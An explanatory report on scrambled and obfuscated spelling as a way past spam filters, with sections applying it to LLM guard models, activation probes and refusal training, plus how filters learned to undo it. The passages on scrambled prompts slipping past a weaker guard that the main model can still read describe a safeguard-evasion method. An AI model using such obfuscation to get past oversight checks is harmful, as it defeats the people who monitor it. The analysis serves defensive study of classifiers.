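# Scrambled spelling against spam filters, LLM content classifiers and refusal training

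## What is letter-scrambling, and who has to read the result?

Letter-scrambling means shuffling the inner letters of a word while leaving the first and last in place, so that "mortgage" becomes "mrotggae". Most people can still make out a sentence written this way, but a program searching for the exact word "mortgage" will not find it. From about 2003, senders of spam (unsolicited bulk email, mostly advertising) used scrambling and several related spelling tricks to get past mail filters, in one case to advertise diplomas.

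The tricks matter again because of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies use these models to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, and also train them to refuse harmful requests. Whether a respelled word gets past either safeguard depends a good deal on its intended reader, who in the case of spam was always a person.

### Four ways to respell a word

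Obfuscation here means any change to spelling that hides a word from software but leaves it readable to people. Scrambling is one kind, and spammers used at least three others.

| Kind | What changes | "mortgage" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambling | The inner letters change order | "mrotggae" |
| Substitution | Digits, symbols or look-alike characters replace letters | "m0rtgage" |
| Insertion | Extra characters or spaces go between the letters | "m_o_r_t_g-a-g-e" |
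| Misspelling | Ordinary letters go missing, change or double | "morgage" |

The insertion example is real. Sharma and Lewis give it in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, drawing on their work at the mail-security firm Proofpoint. In *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, Lee and Ng found 849 obfuscated words in 606 lines of actual spam. Half of them (425) contained inserted characters, 293 contained misspellings, 176 contained substitutions and 68 had spaces added or removed. Some words fell into more than one category because spammers also combined methods. Lee and Ng did not count scrambling separately. Any scrambled words were presumably counted as misspellings, so scrambling, though well known, was probably a minority technique in this sample.

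Scrambling is also much more limited than substitution. Sørensen and Larsen (2008), in *WordAdjust*, repeat a calculation that look-alike characters allow some 600 quintillion spellings of "Viagra". Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's writing systems a code, contains many characters that look the same on screen but have different codes. Scrambling the inner letters of "Viagra" gives only 23 new spellings, because four letters have 24 possible orders and one of those is the correct spelling. "Mortgage" has 359 scrambled spellings, and words of two or three letters have none.

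Scrambling also destroys little information. Two words become indistinguishable only if they share a first letter, a last letter and the same set of inner letters, as "form" and "from" do. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood* ("typoglycemia" is a joking name for the ability to read scrambled words), Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found 1,372 such words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts with a vocabulary of about 1.09 million words. That is roughly 0.12%. When they blanked out these words in 2.5 million sentences, BERT, an early language model, used context to pick the right candidate 96.6% of the time. This was easier than reading a fully scrambled message because the rest of each sentence was spelled normally, but the result suggests that very few scrambled words are truly ambiguous.

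### How well people read scrambled words

Much of what people believe about scrambling comes from a chain message of September 2003. The message, itself scrambled, said that research at Cambridge University had found that the order of a word's letters does not matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. The rest could be "a toatl mses", it said, because the mind reads the word as a whole.

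The chain message cited a Cambridge study that never existed. *The 'Cambridge email'*, a page by reading researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, traces the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham, which found that randomising the middle letters had little or no effect on whether skilled readers understood a text. The researchers also point out that the message was written in a way that made it easy to read. In one sentence of fifteen words, eight were intact. Short grammatical words could not change much, many of the altered letters had only swapped places with a neighbour, and the altered words still sounded roughly right. Scrambling only the middle letters could also have turned the opening into "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery". An older page from the Unit applies the same rule to news sentences and produces words that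 most readers will have to stop for, such as "ineesacrs" for "increases" and "seezueqd" for "squeezed".

*Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) measured how much letter-scrambling slows reading. Thirty students at the University of Durham read eighty sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. The experimenters swapped two neighbouring letters in every content word longer than four letters, which came to about 40% of all words. The students read 255 words a minute with normal spelling. They read 227 with swaps among the inner letters ("probelm"), which is 11% slower, 189 with swaps at the end of the word ("problme"), 26% slower, and 163 with swaps at the beginning ("rpoblem"), 36% slower. They answered comprehension questions accurately, though half of them said there were a few words they did not understand.

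The inner letters do matter, contrary to the chain message, though it was right that the outer ones matter more. The 11% is best treated as a minimum, because swapping two neighbouring letters is about the mildest way to scramble a word and most words in the sentences were intact. Rayner and colleagues expected a higher figure if every word were changed.

The pattern holds for other readers. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, ran a similar experiment with twenty young adults and twenty people over 65. Both groups slowed most when initial letters were swapped and least when inner letters were swapped. Average comprehension was 94%. The experimenters then asked the forty participants to circle any words they could not understand. Thirty-one circled none of the altered words, and nobody circled more than two.

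Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment on replacing letters rather than reordering them. Replacing inner letters with similar-looking ones ("pncblem" for "problem") doubled reading time, using dissimilar ones ("prkylem") tripled it, and replacing the first letter with a dissimilar one ("fyoblem") quadrupled it. These results don't apply directly to spam, because spammers chose their replacements more carefully. A zero looks more like an "o" than an "n" looks like an "r", and a Cyrillic letter with the same shape as a Latin one should not slow the reader at all.

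### The defences

The keyword filter is one of two defences in this report that come from email. It looks for listed words or hand-written patterns. In the kind that Sørensen and Larsen describe, each match (on the word "replica", for instance) adds points to a message's score, and the filter marks the message as spam once the total passes a threshold.

A learned spam filter instead estimates from past mail how strongly each word indicates spam. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a program that counted every token (the unit of text a filter works on, here roughly a word) in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It then used the fifteen most informative tokens in each new message to calculate the probability that the message was spam.

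The other three belong to language models. A guard model is a separate language model that labels a request or a reply as allowed or not. Some guards check the request before the main model runs, while others check the request and reply together. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that checking both improves accuracy because the reply supplies context.

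A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. The model produces those numbers anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

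Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues consider current training methods too fragile to rely on alone, so they add a monitor.

### Detection rate and false positive rate

Comparing these defences requires both the detection rate, which is the share of harmful or unwanted items that a classifier catches, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a filter receives 100 spam messages and 900 legitimate ones, and stops 90 of the spam messages and 9 of the legitimate ones. Its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%.

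Suppose a filter stops 90% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages. If 100 of 1,000 messages are spam, it stops 90 of them and 9 legitimate messages, so one in eleven stopped messages is legitimate. If only 10 are spam, it stops 9 of them and about 10 legitimate messages, so more than half of the stopped messages are legitimate. Chatbot operators need very low false positive rates because harmful requests are presumably a small part of their traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use, and that the rate was later reduced to 0.05%.

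A spam filter has to be judged by both how much spam it catches and how much legitimate mail it blocks. Graham found that one line of code checking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. He later switched to a learned filter, partly because stricter rules produced more false positives and, for most users, losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as receiving spam.

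The false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless prompts are tested. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares guard models at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were everyday instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones merely sounded dangerous. WildGuard, another guard model, caught at least 97.5% in both cases. Probes can have the same problem. Those in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

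Ordinary typing errors are the most important harmless examples to include when testing a classifier on obfuscated text. A classifier that flagged every strange spelling would catch all scrambled text, but it would also block many people who type badly or are writing in their second language. A high detection rate on scrambled text is therefore hard to interpret unless the same test included harmless text with mistakes.

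### Who the intended reader is

Disguising a message is only useful if the intended reader can still decode it. An advertiser could encrypt a message so that no content filter would recognise it, but customers couldn't read it either, so they wouldn't buy anything. Graham called the message the spammers' Achilles heel because, whatever else they changed, "they have to deliver their message". Obfuscation relies on the reader being better at decoding the text than the classifier, and how much better depends on who or what fills each role.

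**In email and website comments, a classifier checks what one person writes to another.** The reader is good at decoding scrambled words, as the experiments above show, but did not ask for the message and has little reason to struggle with it. Graham put the response rate to spam at 15 per million at best. A sender who gets so few responses can hardly risk losing readers to spellings such as "seezueqd", so the scrambling has to stay light. Light scrambling is probably also the easiest for software to undo, which would limit how far spammers could take the trick.

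**Some systems place a separate classifier between the user and the main model.** *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is one such guard. It labels each prompt before the main model receives it, and its developers include disguised text among the inputs it should handle. The main model may read scrambled text well. Sperduti and Moreo cite work in which GPT-4 coped well with heavily garbled text, even though scrambling breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens. The main model will also process every word of a tiresome message that a human stranger would delete. The guard is often the smaller model, to reduce costs. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, protected Claude Opus 4 with classifiers they built from the smaller Claude Haiku models. If the main model can read a spelling that the guard cannot, a scrambled prompt can get past the guard and still be understood, just as scrambled spam could get past a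 filter and be understood by a person.

Disguising a request can also make a model less useful to the person who sends it. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy was 74.2% on the plain versions and fell to 49% and 32.3% under two methods of disguise. Neither method was letter-scrambling, so the figures don't measure how much scrambling would reduce accuracy, but they do show that the loss can be large and that it varies a lot between methods.

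The defender of a language model has two options that mail filters never had. First, a guard can check the model's reply, which may be in plain English even if the request was scrambled. A mail filter has to decide whether to deliver a message before the recipient can react to it. Second, a probe can use the main model's activations. If the model has recovered the meaning of a scrambled word, its activations should contain some trace of that meaning, although a probe trained only on ordinary spelling might miss it.

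**With refusal training alone, the model that reads the request must also refuse it.** A spam filter that let "m0rtgage" through had failed to recognise a word that the recipient recognised at once. A model that failed in the same way would be no use to the sender, because it has to decode the request before it can give a helpful answer.

A model that can read a scrambled request may still fail to refuse it. Developers teach refusal with examples, and if nearly all of those are in ordinary spelling, a model might learn to understand scrambled requests in general without learning to decline the harmful ones. The spam record offers little evidence about such a gap within one system. The closest counterpart in email is the recipient who has deciphered the advertisement and is deciding whether to buy. Nobody expected odd spelling to make recipients more willing to buy, and it probably made them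 less willing. Experiments on models are needed to find out whether it weakens their refusals.

Commercial chatbots usually combine refusal training with guards or probes, so a tester who sends a scrambled request to a finished product and gets a refusal may not be able to tell which safeguard caused it. To measure refusal training by itself, the tester has to query the model with the other safeguards switched off.

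## Did scrambled spelling defeat spam filters?

Scrambled spelling defeated keyword filters but mostly failed against learned ones. A keyword filter misses a listed word when a spammer spells it in a way the rule's author did not foresee. A learned filter may also miss the first message or two with a new spelling, but once it has counted those messages as spam, the spelling becomes evidence against every later message that contains it, sometimes stronger evidence than the ordinary word. Learned filters had weaknesses, but respelling was a poor way to exploit them.

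### Why keyword filters failed

Many early filters were lists of rules that users wrote by hand. Brian Hayes points out in *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007) that a rule rejecting any message with "Free softwares!!" in the subject line doesn't stop the next message, which advertises "Cheap softwares!!". Respelling exploits the same weakness with less work, because the spammer can keep the sales pitch and change a few characters. In March 2004 eWeek reported that many anti-spam products had relied on keywords as recently as a year before. Spammers had got past them with commas, spaces, exclamation marks and misspellings such as "V!agra".

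Keyword filters could use looser rules, such as one that accepts either an "o" or a zero in "mortgage", but these helped only in part. Lee and Ng tested CMOScript, a program that generated such patterns for the filter SpamAssassin, on twelve obfuscated words from real spam. It missed six, and it did especially badly where spammers had added or removed ordinary letters. Such patterns also require the letters to be in the right order, so they do little against scrambling. To catch every scrambled "mortgage", a filter would need to list all 359 spellings or ignore the order of the inner letters.

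Looser rules also match more innocent text. Hayes points out that a rule allowing any number of extra characters between the letters of "Viagra" would find matches everywhere. The shortest example he found in a dictionary was "vicar general".

### How a learned filter scores a message

Graham's 2002 filter turns its counts of each word into a spam probability. If the word has appeared b times in the user's spam and g times in the user's legitimate mail, and the collection holds B spam and G legitimate messages, the probability is

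(b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Suppose a word has appeared 40 times in 4,000 spam messages and 5 times in 4,000 legitimate ones. Its rate in spam is 40/4,000, or 0.01. Graham doubled the legitimate count to reduce false positives, so its rate in legitimate mail is treated as 10/4,000, or 0.0025. The word's spam probability is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. A word that had appeared only in spam got 0.99, and one found only in legitimate mail got 0.01. A word that had appeared in neither got 0.4, a value Graham found by trial and error. He reasoned that a new word is probably fairly innocent, because "spam words tend to be all too familiar."

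The filter then has to combine the evidence from different words. For two pieces of evidence with probabilities a and b, Graham, in *Probability*, gives the formula

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

His example is a stranger who may be a basketball player. If being over seven feet tall makes this 60% likely, and carrying a basketball makes it 72% likely, the two together make it 79.4% likely.

The formula is easier to follow in odds. A probability a corresponds to odds of a/(1 − a), so 60% is 1.5 to 1 and 72% is about 2.57 to 1. Combining the two means multiplying their odds, which gives about 3.86 to 1, or 79.4% again. The filter does the same with each additional word. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, lists spam probabilities of .9612 for "refinance", .9862 for "lenders" and .9995 for "mortgage". Those are odds of about 25, 71 and 2,000 to 1, which combine to about 3.5 million to 1.

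That last figure should not be taken literally, because the formula treats words as independent, although "refinance" and "mortgage" tend to occur in the same messages. Tim Peters (2002), a developer of the free learned filter SpamBayes, also showed that the formula agrees with Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, only if spam and legitimate mail are equally common. Graham had left out the true proportion of spam because it changed from hour to hour in his own mail.

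SpamBayes' *Background Reading* reports that Graham's formula also gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, including the messages it got wrong. SpamBayes replaced it with a method that calculates separate scores for spam and legitimate mail, and labels a message "unsure" when both are high or both are low. Graham's multiplication is still good enough for following what happens to a respelled word.

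### What a new spelling does to the score

By August 2003 Graham's filter held these values, with the odds worked out from them:

| Token | Spam probability | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|
| A word never met before | .4 | 0.67 to 1 |
| "S" on its own in the subject line | .9427 | 16 to 1 |
| "Viagra" | .9848 | 65 to 1 |
| "mortgage" | .9995 | 2,000 to 1 |
| "V1agra" | .9998 | 5,000 to 1 |

Replacing "Viagra" with a spelling that is new to the filter lowers the word's spam odds from 65:1 to 0.67:1, which cuts the message's total odds almost a hundredfold. Replacing it with "V1agra", which the filter has already counted, raises the total about 77-fold. A misspelling therefore helps only while it is new. Graham concluded that a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in a message, and that one who failed would "merely teach the filter all the new misspellings". Breaking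 words up with spaces was no better, because legitimate mail rarely contains stray letters, so a stray "S" soon became evidence of spam.

In practice, even a brand-new spelling reduced the filter's estimated odds of spam by less than a factor of a hundred. A word with a score of .4 is close to neutral and would seldom be among the fifteen that Graham's filter used. Another token would take its place, often one from a link or from the headers, the technical lines that record a message's sender and route. In one spam that Graham analyzed in 2002, more than fifteen tokens had the maximum score of .99, so hiding one or two of them would not have changed the result.

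Filters differed in how many times a new spelling had to appear before it counted as evidence. Graham's ignored any word that had appeared fewer than three times, so a new misspelling probably worked for about two messages to each recipient. SpamBayes reacted sooner. In *Weird Spam*, Tony Meyer (2004) posted the scores behind one of its classifications. A word that had appeared in one spam and no legitimate mail had a spam probability of .845, or odds of 5.4 to 1. The odds rose to 9.9 to 1 after two spams, 28 to 1 after six, and 94 to 1 after twenty-one.

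A filter that reacts quickly by giving weight to words that appear only once in its training data is also easily swayed. In November 2002, Peters used this to explain why a spam message scored 0.000 on arrival and 1.000 after the user added it to the training collection. He expected such swings when users trained the filter only on its mistakes.

The gap between 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1 is probably specific to Graham's mail. Much of his legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned Viagra, which, as he noted, lowered the ordinary word's score. The 5,000 to 1 may be a preset value rather than a measurement. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) explains that he had begun to assign .9999 to words that had appeared only in spam and more than ten times, and .9998, or about 5,000 to 1, to those that had appeared less often. If he still used those values in August, the score for "V1agra" means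 only that a handful of spammers had written it and none of his correspondents had. For a user whose friends never wrote about Viagra either, the ordinary spelling could have scored .9999, slightly higher than the misspelling. The misspelling would then not have helped the spammer, but it wouldn't have made the message easier to catch.

The spam that got through is better evidence than the score of any one word. Between 10 December 2002 and 10 January 2003, Graham received about 1,750 spam messages, and his filter missed four. Two contained words common in his own mail, one was carefully worded and had innocent headers, and the last was a few neutral sentences and a link. By his account, none of them got through because of its spelling, although spammers were already misspelling words and breaking them up. The filter had by then wrongly blocked 5 of about 7,740 legitimate messages, a false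 positive rate of about 0.06%, though he thought the sample was too small to trust.

### Scrambled messages

All these figures concern substitution and other tricks. There is much less evidence on scrambling itself, though spammers did try it. One message from 2003 offered a "full dmlpoia form non accieertdd uneveriitiss", with four of the six words scrambled. A learned filter would presumably have had no record of the three long words and would have treated "form", a scrambled "from", as an ordinary word. Its classification would have depended on the rest of the message, including the headers and any link.

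Long words have many more scrambled spellings than short ones. "Diploma" has 119, "accredited" has 10,079 and "universities" has 302,399. A program that scrambled "universities" again for every message would hardly ever repeat a spelling. But long words are presumably also the hardest to read when scrambled.

The chain message about Cambridge University provided an accidental test of scrambled text when it reached users of the SpamBayes filter in September 2003. Tim Stone's copy scored a "solid unsure", and he forwarded it to the developers' mailing list. Raines (2003) replied that the same text had scored 0.00, meaning legitimate, and that the filter had been missing a lot of spam lately. Peters (2003), in *An interesting email with interesting ramifications*, reported that Stone's email quoting the text scored 0% because of clues that it came from a colleague on a familiar list.

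The chain message wasn't selling anything, so none of these filters had let spam through. But the scores fit the idea that scrambling removes most of the words a filter can use, so it has to rely on the sender and the setting.

Peters did not expect spammers to adopt scrambling widely, because "spam's goal is to sell, not just to be comprehensible". Some low-quality spam was already full of misspellings, but SpamBayes still caught most of it by its links and headers.

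The Wall Street Journal column *Spammers, Human Mind Do Battle Over Spelling* (Hanrahan and Fry, 2004) reports that Commtouch, a maker of anti-spam software, believed spammers were using scrambled words to get past filters that examined content. Commtouch sold a different kind of filter, and its evidence was another copy of the chain message. Hanrahan and Fry were not persuaded. People can tell that a word is scrambled even while they read it, and the columnists saw no reason filters could not learn to do the same after some delay.

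### How many spellings spammers used

A spammer who never used the same spelling twice could in theory have kept evading a learned filter. Sørensen and Larsen's figure of 600 quintillion (6 × 10²⁰) spellings of "Viagra" comes from a humorous web page by Rob Cockerham, and Hayes explains the calculation. Look-alike characters alone give 62,424 spellings (3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17). Cockerham then allowed any of 192 characters in each of seven positions before, between and after the letters, which multiplied the total by 192⁷.

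Nearly all of the 600 quintillion spellings therefore come from inserted characters rather than look-alikes. Hayes objected that random insertions mostly produce strings that people can't read either. A realistic count would leave those out but include tricks that Cockerham ignored, such as doubled letters. Hayes thought it safe to say there are at least a million readable spellings.

Spammers used a tiny fraction of the possible spellings of "Viagra". Hayes read about 10,000 of the spam messages he had received and found 113 spellings, not counting words that spammers had broken up with hidden web-page code. He then searched for those spellings in all 88,324 spam messages he had collected over three years. The plain spellings "Viagra", "viagra" and "VIAGRA" were by far the most common, and "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times. A misspelling often appeared repeatedly for a few months and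 then disappeared for a while, and several tended to come and go together, so Hayes suspected that a few people were sending most of these messages.

Only a few spellings appeared just once. Three of them, all from a few days in June 2006, looked like the output of a program that generated random variants, but nothing similar arrived afterwards. Hayes's method would have missed some one-off spellings, because he searched the full collection only for those he had already found in the sample. Still, if many spammers had generated a new spelling for every message, 10,000 messages would probably have contained far more than 113 spellings.

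Hayes's own filter sent nearly all the Viagra messages to the junk folder, however they spelled the word. He wondered why spammers sent thousands of messages without disguising the word if they needed to, and why they bothered disguising it if they did not. Perhaps their mail met many different filters, and they could not easily tell which spelling worked against which. John Graham-Cumming analysed 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004 and found simple tricks with spacing and characters in only 20% of them.

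### Could new spellings outrun the filter?

Lee and Ng thought disguised spellings could defeat spam filters. They accepted that a filter trained on examples would learn to recognise "mort gage" after seeing it a few times, but they considered the number of ways to disguise a word "essentially unlimited" and doubted that any standard learning method would encounter them all in a reasonable time. Sharma and Lewis note that vendors of commercial filters have to keep adding new spellings to the filter's vocabulary, and that the filter lags behind the spammers in the meantime.

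Some users also thought scrambled spelling was getting spam past filters. Levison (2003), in *Consider bad spelling a sign of spam*, complained that many messages with spellings like "bfuqclvfphz" had recently got past SpamBayes. A developer replied that such a word would hardly ever affect the score, because SpamBayes gave new words a neutral 0.5 and ignored words scoring between 0.4 and 0.6. The word would count only if it had appeared before, and then as evidence of spam.

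Levison proposed that SpamBayes check messages against a dictionary and treat a high share of misspelled words as suspicious. If this worked, it would largely answer Lee and Ng, because the filter would no longer need training on each spelling.

Meyer (2004), in *Consider bad spelling a sign of spam*, gave the SpamBayes filter one extra clue for each message, the percentage of its words that were in an English dictionary, and tested it on 3,668 legitimate messages and 4,099 spam messages. The filter missed 20 spam messages with or without the clue, and false positives fell from 6 to 5 with it. When he repeated the test with a filter that also used pairs of words, the clue improved neither count, and in one variant the filter missed two more spam messages. The most likely explanation is that SpamBayes, which missed only 0.49% of the spam without the clue, was already catching almost all the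 misspelled spam in this collection by other means.

Lee and Ng correctly argue that a filter that uses only whole words can't recognize a misspelling missing from its training data, which is why they built a program to restore the original spelling. This matters less when a filter examines a whole email, because the disguised word is one piece of evidence among many. SpamBayes's developers found that they could build very good classifiers from message bodies alone or from headers alone, and that using both was best. Spammers also sent the same misspelling hundreds of times, which made it easier for filters to learn. Scrambling would work much better against a filter that received only a short text, with no headers or links, especially if the sender scrambled every message differently.

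### Adding ordinary words

Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* gives one reason why respelling did so poorly. Tricks such as spaces between letters, look-alike characters and unusual encodings interfere with how a filter splits up and recognises words, but they don't change the statistics it relies on, and they leave traces that rarely occur in legitimate mail. A spammer can attack the statistics directly by keeping the suspicious words and adding words that are common in legitimate messages.

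Wittel and Wu tested this in 2004 with one short spam message advertising a spyware remover. They used two filters: SpamBayes and CRM114, which looks at sequences of several words. They drew on a collection of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, training SpamBayes on all of them and CRM114 only on those it got wrong. Both filters recognised the original advertisement as spam. Wittel and Wu then added between 10 and 400 random words to it, taking them either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words, and produced 1,000 versions at each length. SpamBayes classified them as follows:

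| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

With a hundred common words added, 94% of the messages passed as legitimate, although the advertisement was still in plain spelling. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, as 735 of the 1,000 messages with a hundred common words still passed. CRM114 caught every message in both tests. Adding common words tended to push its scores further towards spam, possibly because some of the random sequences resembled sequences in spam it had already processed.

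The experiment used only one advertisement, and the two filters differed in both training and design, so it can't show why one failed and the other did not. Wittel and Wu also did not retrain SpamBayes on the padded messages, as a user would have done in time. Their result for dictionary words conflicts with Graham-Cumming's earlier finding that random words did not help a short spam. Graham had not seen random words help spammers much either, because most of the words they picked had never appeared in his mail and so counted as neutral. Common words are different because nearly everyone's legitimate mail contains them.

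Graham thought spammers were likely to succeed only if they rewrote the whole sales pitch in ordinary language. Their software could misspell words or insert random ones, but it could not rewrite a pitch. "It would take AI to do that," he remarked in 2003. He also expected a neutral pitch to sell less. Still, he found spam with a few bland sentences and a link the hardest to catch, and it made up most of the 0.3% of spam that his filter was missing that summer.

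### Personal and shared filters

Graham got his results with a filter trained only on his own mail. He wrote about the programming language Lisp, and his correspondents mentioned it often while spammers never did, so the word "Lisp" was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. A spammer could not know which words would have this effect for which recipient. In Meyer's example, a spam that had scored 1% for another SpamBayes user scored 99% for him. Brunton, in *Spam*, quotes a research finding that performance varied much more between users than between classification algorithms. Graham's rate of over 99.7% therefore depended partly on his mail, and the same method might do worse in a filter serving a whole company or internet provider.

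Spammers can also test their messages against a shared filter. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham was pessimistic about network-level filters because spammers are good at getting past a fixed obstacle. One company was already offering to run a customer's mailing through SpamAssassin and report whether the filter would stop it. Wittel and Wu add that a spammer could open an account inside an organisation and test messages against its filter. Graham-Cumming had shown that a spammer could find individual words that would get a spam past a particular filter. Wittel and Wu thought this was too much work to reach one person, but might be worthwhile against a large group sharing the same configuration. A spammer who could test messages against a filter could also try new spellings and send only those that got through.

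With personal filters, the spammer would need a separate test mailing for each change and would learn little about anyone else's filter from the result. But each filter also has to learn each new spelling separately. If "V1agra" gets past every recipient's filter twice, a spammer with a million addresses can deliver two million messages before the spelling stops working.

In *So Far, So Good*, Graham proposed combining the two approaches. Users would keep their own filters but pool the words most typical of spam. The filter would run when a user opened the mailbox instead of when the mail arrived. By then, thousands of other people would probably have received the same message, and the new spelling might already be on the pooled list.

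## How did spam filters learn to undo it?

A shared word list shortens the time a new spelling can get past filters, but somebody still has to receive the spelling before it gets onto the list. Normalisation avoids that delay by restoring obfuscated text to ordinary spelling before a filter classifies it, so "mrotggae" counts as "mortgage" even if no spammer has used that arrangement before.

Scrambling is the easiest disguise to reverse. Other disguises took more work, at least one tool failed on mixtures of them, and the most accurate program was too slow for a busy mail server. Several developers took the simpler approach of having the filter detect a disguise and count it as a sign of spam.

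### Sorting the letters

"Mortgage" has six inner letters: o, r, t, g, a and g. They have 6!/2! = 360 arrangements, including the correct one, because swapping the two g's changes nothing. A filter can catch them all without listing them by keeping the first and last letters in place and sorting the inner ones alphabetically. Every arrangement then becomes "maggorte", because they all contain the same letters.

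The software prepares a table in advance by sorting the inner letters of each word on the filter's list, so that "maggorte" points to "mortgage". When a message arrives, the software sorts the inner letters of each word in the same way and looks up the result. If it finds an entry, it replaces the scrambled word with the listed one. Each word takes one short sort and one lookup, however many arrangements it has. A spammer gains nothing by scrambling "universities" differently in every message, since all 302,400 arrangements lead to the same entry.

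Sorting letters also merges real words such as "form" and "from", or "trial" and "trail". If "trial" is on the list because spammers offer free trials, an email about a hiking trail will match it by mistake. The software can avoid this by not sorting dictionary words, but then a spammer can write "free trail" and get through. This loophole is small because very few English words can be rearranged into another word this way, and most of those are of no use to an advertiser.

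### WordAdjust

Sørensen and Larsen built a program of this kind, WordAdjust, as a student project at Aalborg University. It repairs each message and then passes it to the rule-based filter SpamAssassin, which by default marks a message as spam at five points.

WordAdjust compares each word in the message with each word on a blacklist, without sorting their letters, and substitutes the blacklisted word if the two have the same length and the same letters. The simplified code that Sørensen and Larsen print does not check the first and last letters. If the full program works the same way, it will turn "caliper" into "replica".

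To test WordAdjust's unscrambling, researchers selected 150 spam messages containing at least one word that would trigger a SpamAssassin rule. They scrambled those words, scored the messages, ran WordAdjust and scored them again. The average score rose by 2.9 points, or 56.3%.

Those two figures imply an average of about 5.2 points before the repair and 8.1 after it. The average scrambled message was therefore already slightly over the threshold, even though Sørensen and Larsen had switched off SpamAssassin's online checks, such as its lists of web addresses known from spam. They do not report how many of the 150 messages the repair pushed over the threshold.

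The effect could be much larger in individual messages. One advertisement for replica watches, disguised with look-alike characters, scored 2.6 points, all for a faulty identifier in its headers. After the repair it scored 11, because three rules about the word "replica" applied.

The 56.3% is a poor guide to real scrambled spam, though, because Sørensen and Larsen made the disguises from their own word list and WordAdjust used the same list to repair them. When they disguised the same words with look-alike characters instead, the gain was again 2.9 points. The test mostly measured how many points SpamAssassin assigned to those words.

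In a more realistic test, Sørensen and Larsen used spam they had not altered. They ran all of WordAdjust's repairs on three sets of 100 messages that SpamAssassin had scored below five. The repairs raised the scores of 10, 8 and 12 messages above five. Because the test included only spam that SpamAssassin had missed, the share of all spam affected would be smaller. They do not report how many of the messages contained scrambled words.

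The test also included only spam, so the false positive rate is unknown. A faulty repair that turned an innocent word into a blacklisted one would have counted as a success.

### Two disguises at once

WordAdjust has a separate repair for each disguise. It uses a table to replace look-alike characters with ordinary letters. For misspellings, it splits words into overlapping pairs of letters and counts how many pairs two words share in roughly the same position. "Replica" has six pairs (re, ep, pl, li, ic, ca), and "re*plica" still contains five of them, so the program can recognise the word. Every misspelling in the tests was a single inserted asterisk, which is a mild disguise, and repairing it gained an average of 2.7 points.

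Sørensen and Larsen then applied both look-alike characters and scrambling to the same words. Replacing the look-alikes alone did not change the average score, because the words were still scrambled. The score rose only when the program also unscrambled them. The program has to restore the original characters before it can compare the letters.

If a word is both scrambled and misspelled, the repairs fail in any order. An extra character changes the word's length, so the unscrambler rejects it. The misspelling repair fails too, because scrambling breaks up the pairs of adjacent letters. For example, "rlpceia", a scrambled "replica", shares no pair with the original. Sørensen and Larsen report this as a limit of their program but give no measurements. They add that words with all three disguises become more or less unreadable, which would also put off customers.

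### A model of how spammers write

Lee and Ng's 2005 program handles several disguises with one method, a hidden Markov model. This is a statistical model in which a sequence of unseen states produces a sequence of visible symbols. Here, the unseen states are the letters the spammer meant, and the visible symbols are the characters in the message.

The states come from a dictionary of 45,475 words arranged as a tree. Words with the same beginning share a path, so "act", "actor", "actress" and "action" all start along a-c-t and then divide. The whole tree has 110,919 states. Writing a word means following one path through the tree, and at each step the model allows three possibilities:

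- The writer moves to the next letter and types a character for it, either the letter itself or a substitute.
- The writer stays at the same letter and types an extra character, as in "mort***gage".
- The writer moves to the next letter without typing anything, so that a letter goes missing.

The model gives each possibility a probability, and for moves along the tree this depends on how common the words are in ordinary email. If words beginning with "mort" occur 100 times in a collection and 80 of those continue with "g", the move to "g" gets 80% of the probability the model assigns to moving forward.

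For the typed characters, Lee and Ng use a formula that compares the character O with the intended letter X:

P(O | X) = exp(Σₖ λₖfₖ(O, X)) / Σ_O′ exp(Σₖ λₖfₖ(O′, X))

Each f measures one kind of similarity, such as whether O and X are the same character, look alike or sound alike. Each λ is a weight the program estimated from 160 lines of spam that Lee and Ng had corrected by hand. The division makes the probabilities of the 70 possible characters add up to one.

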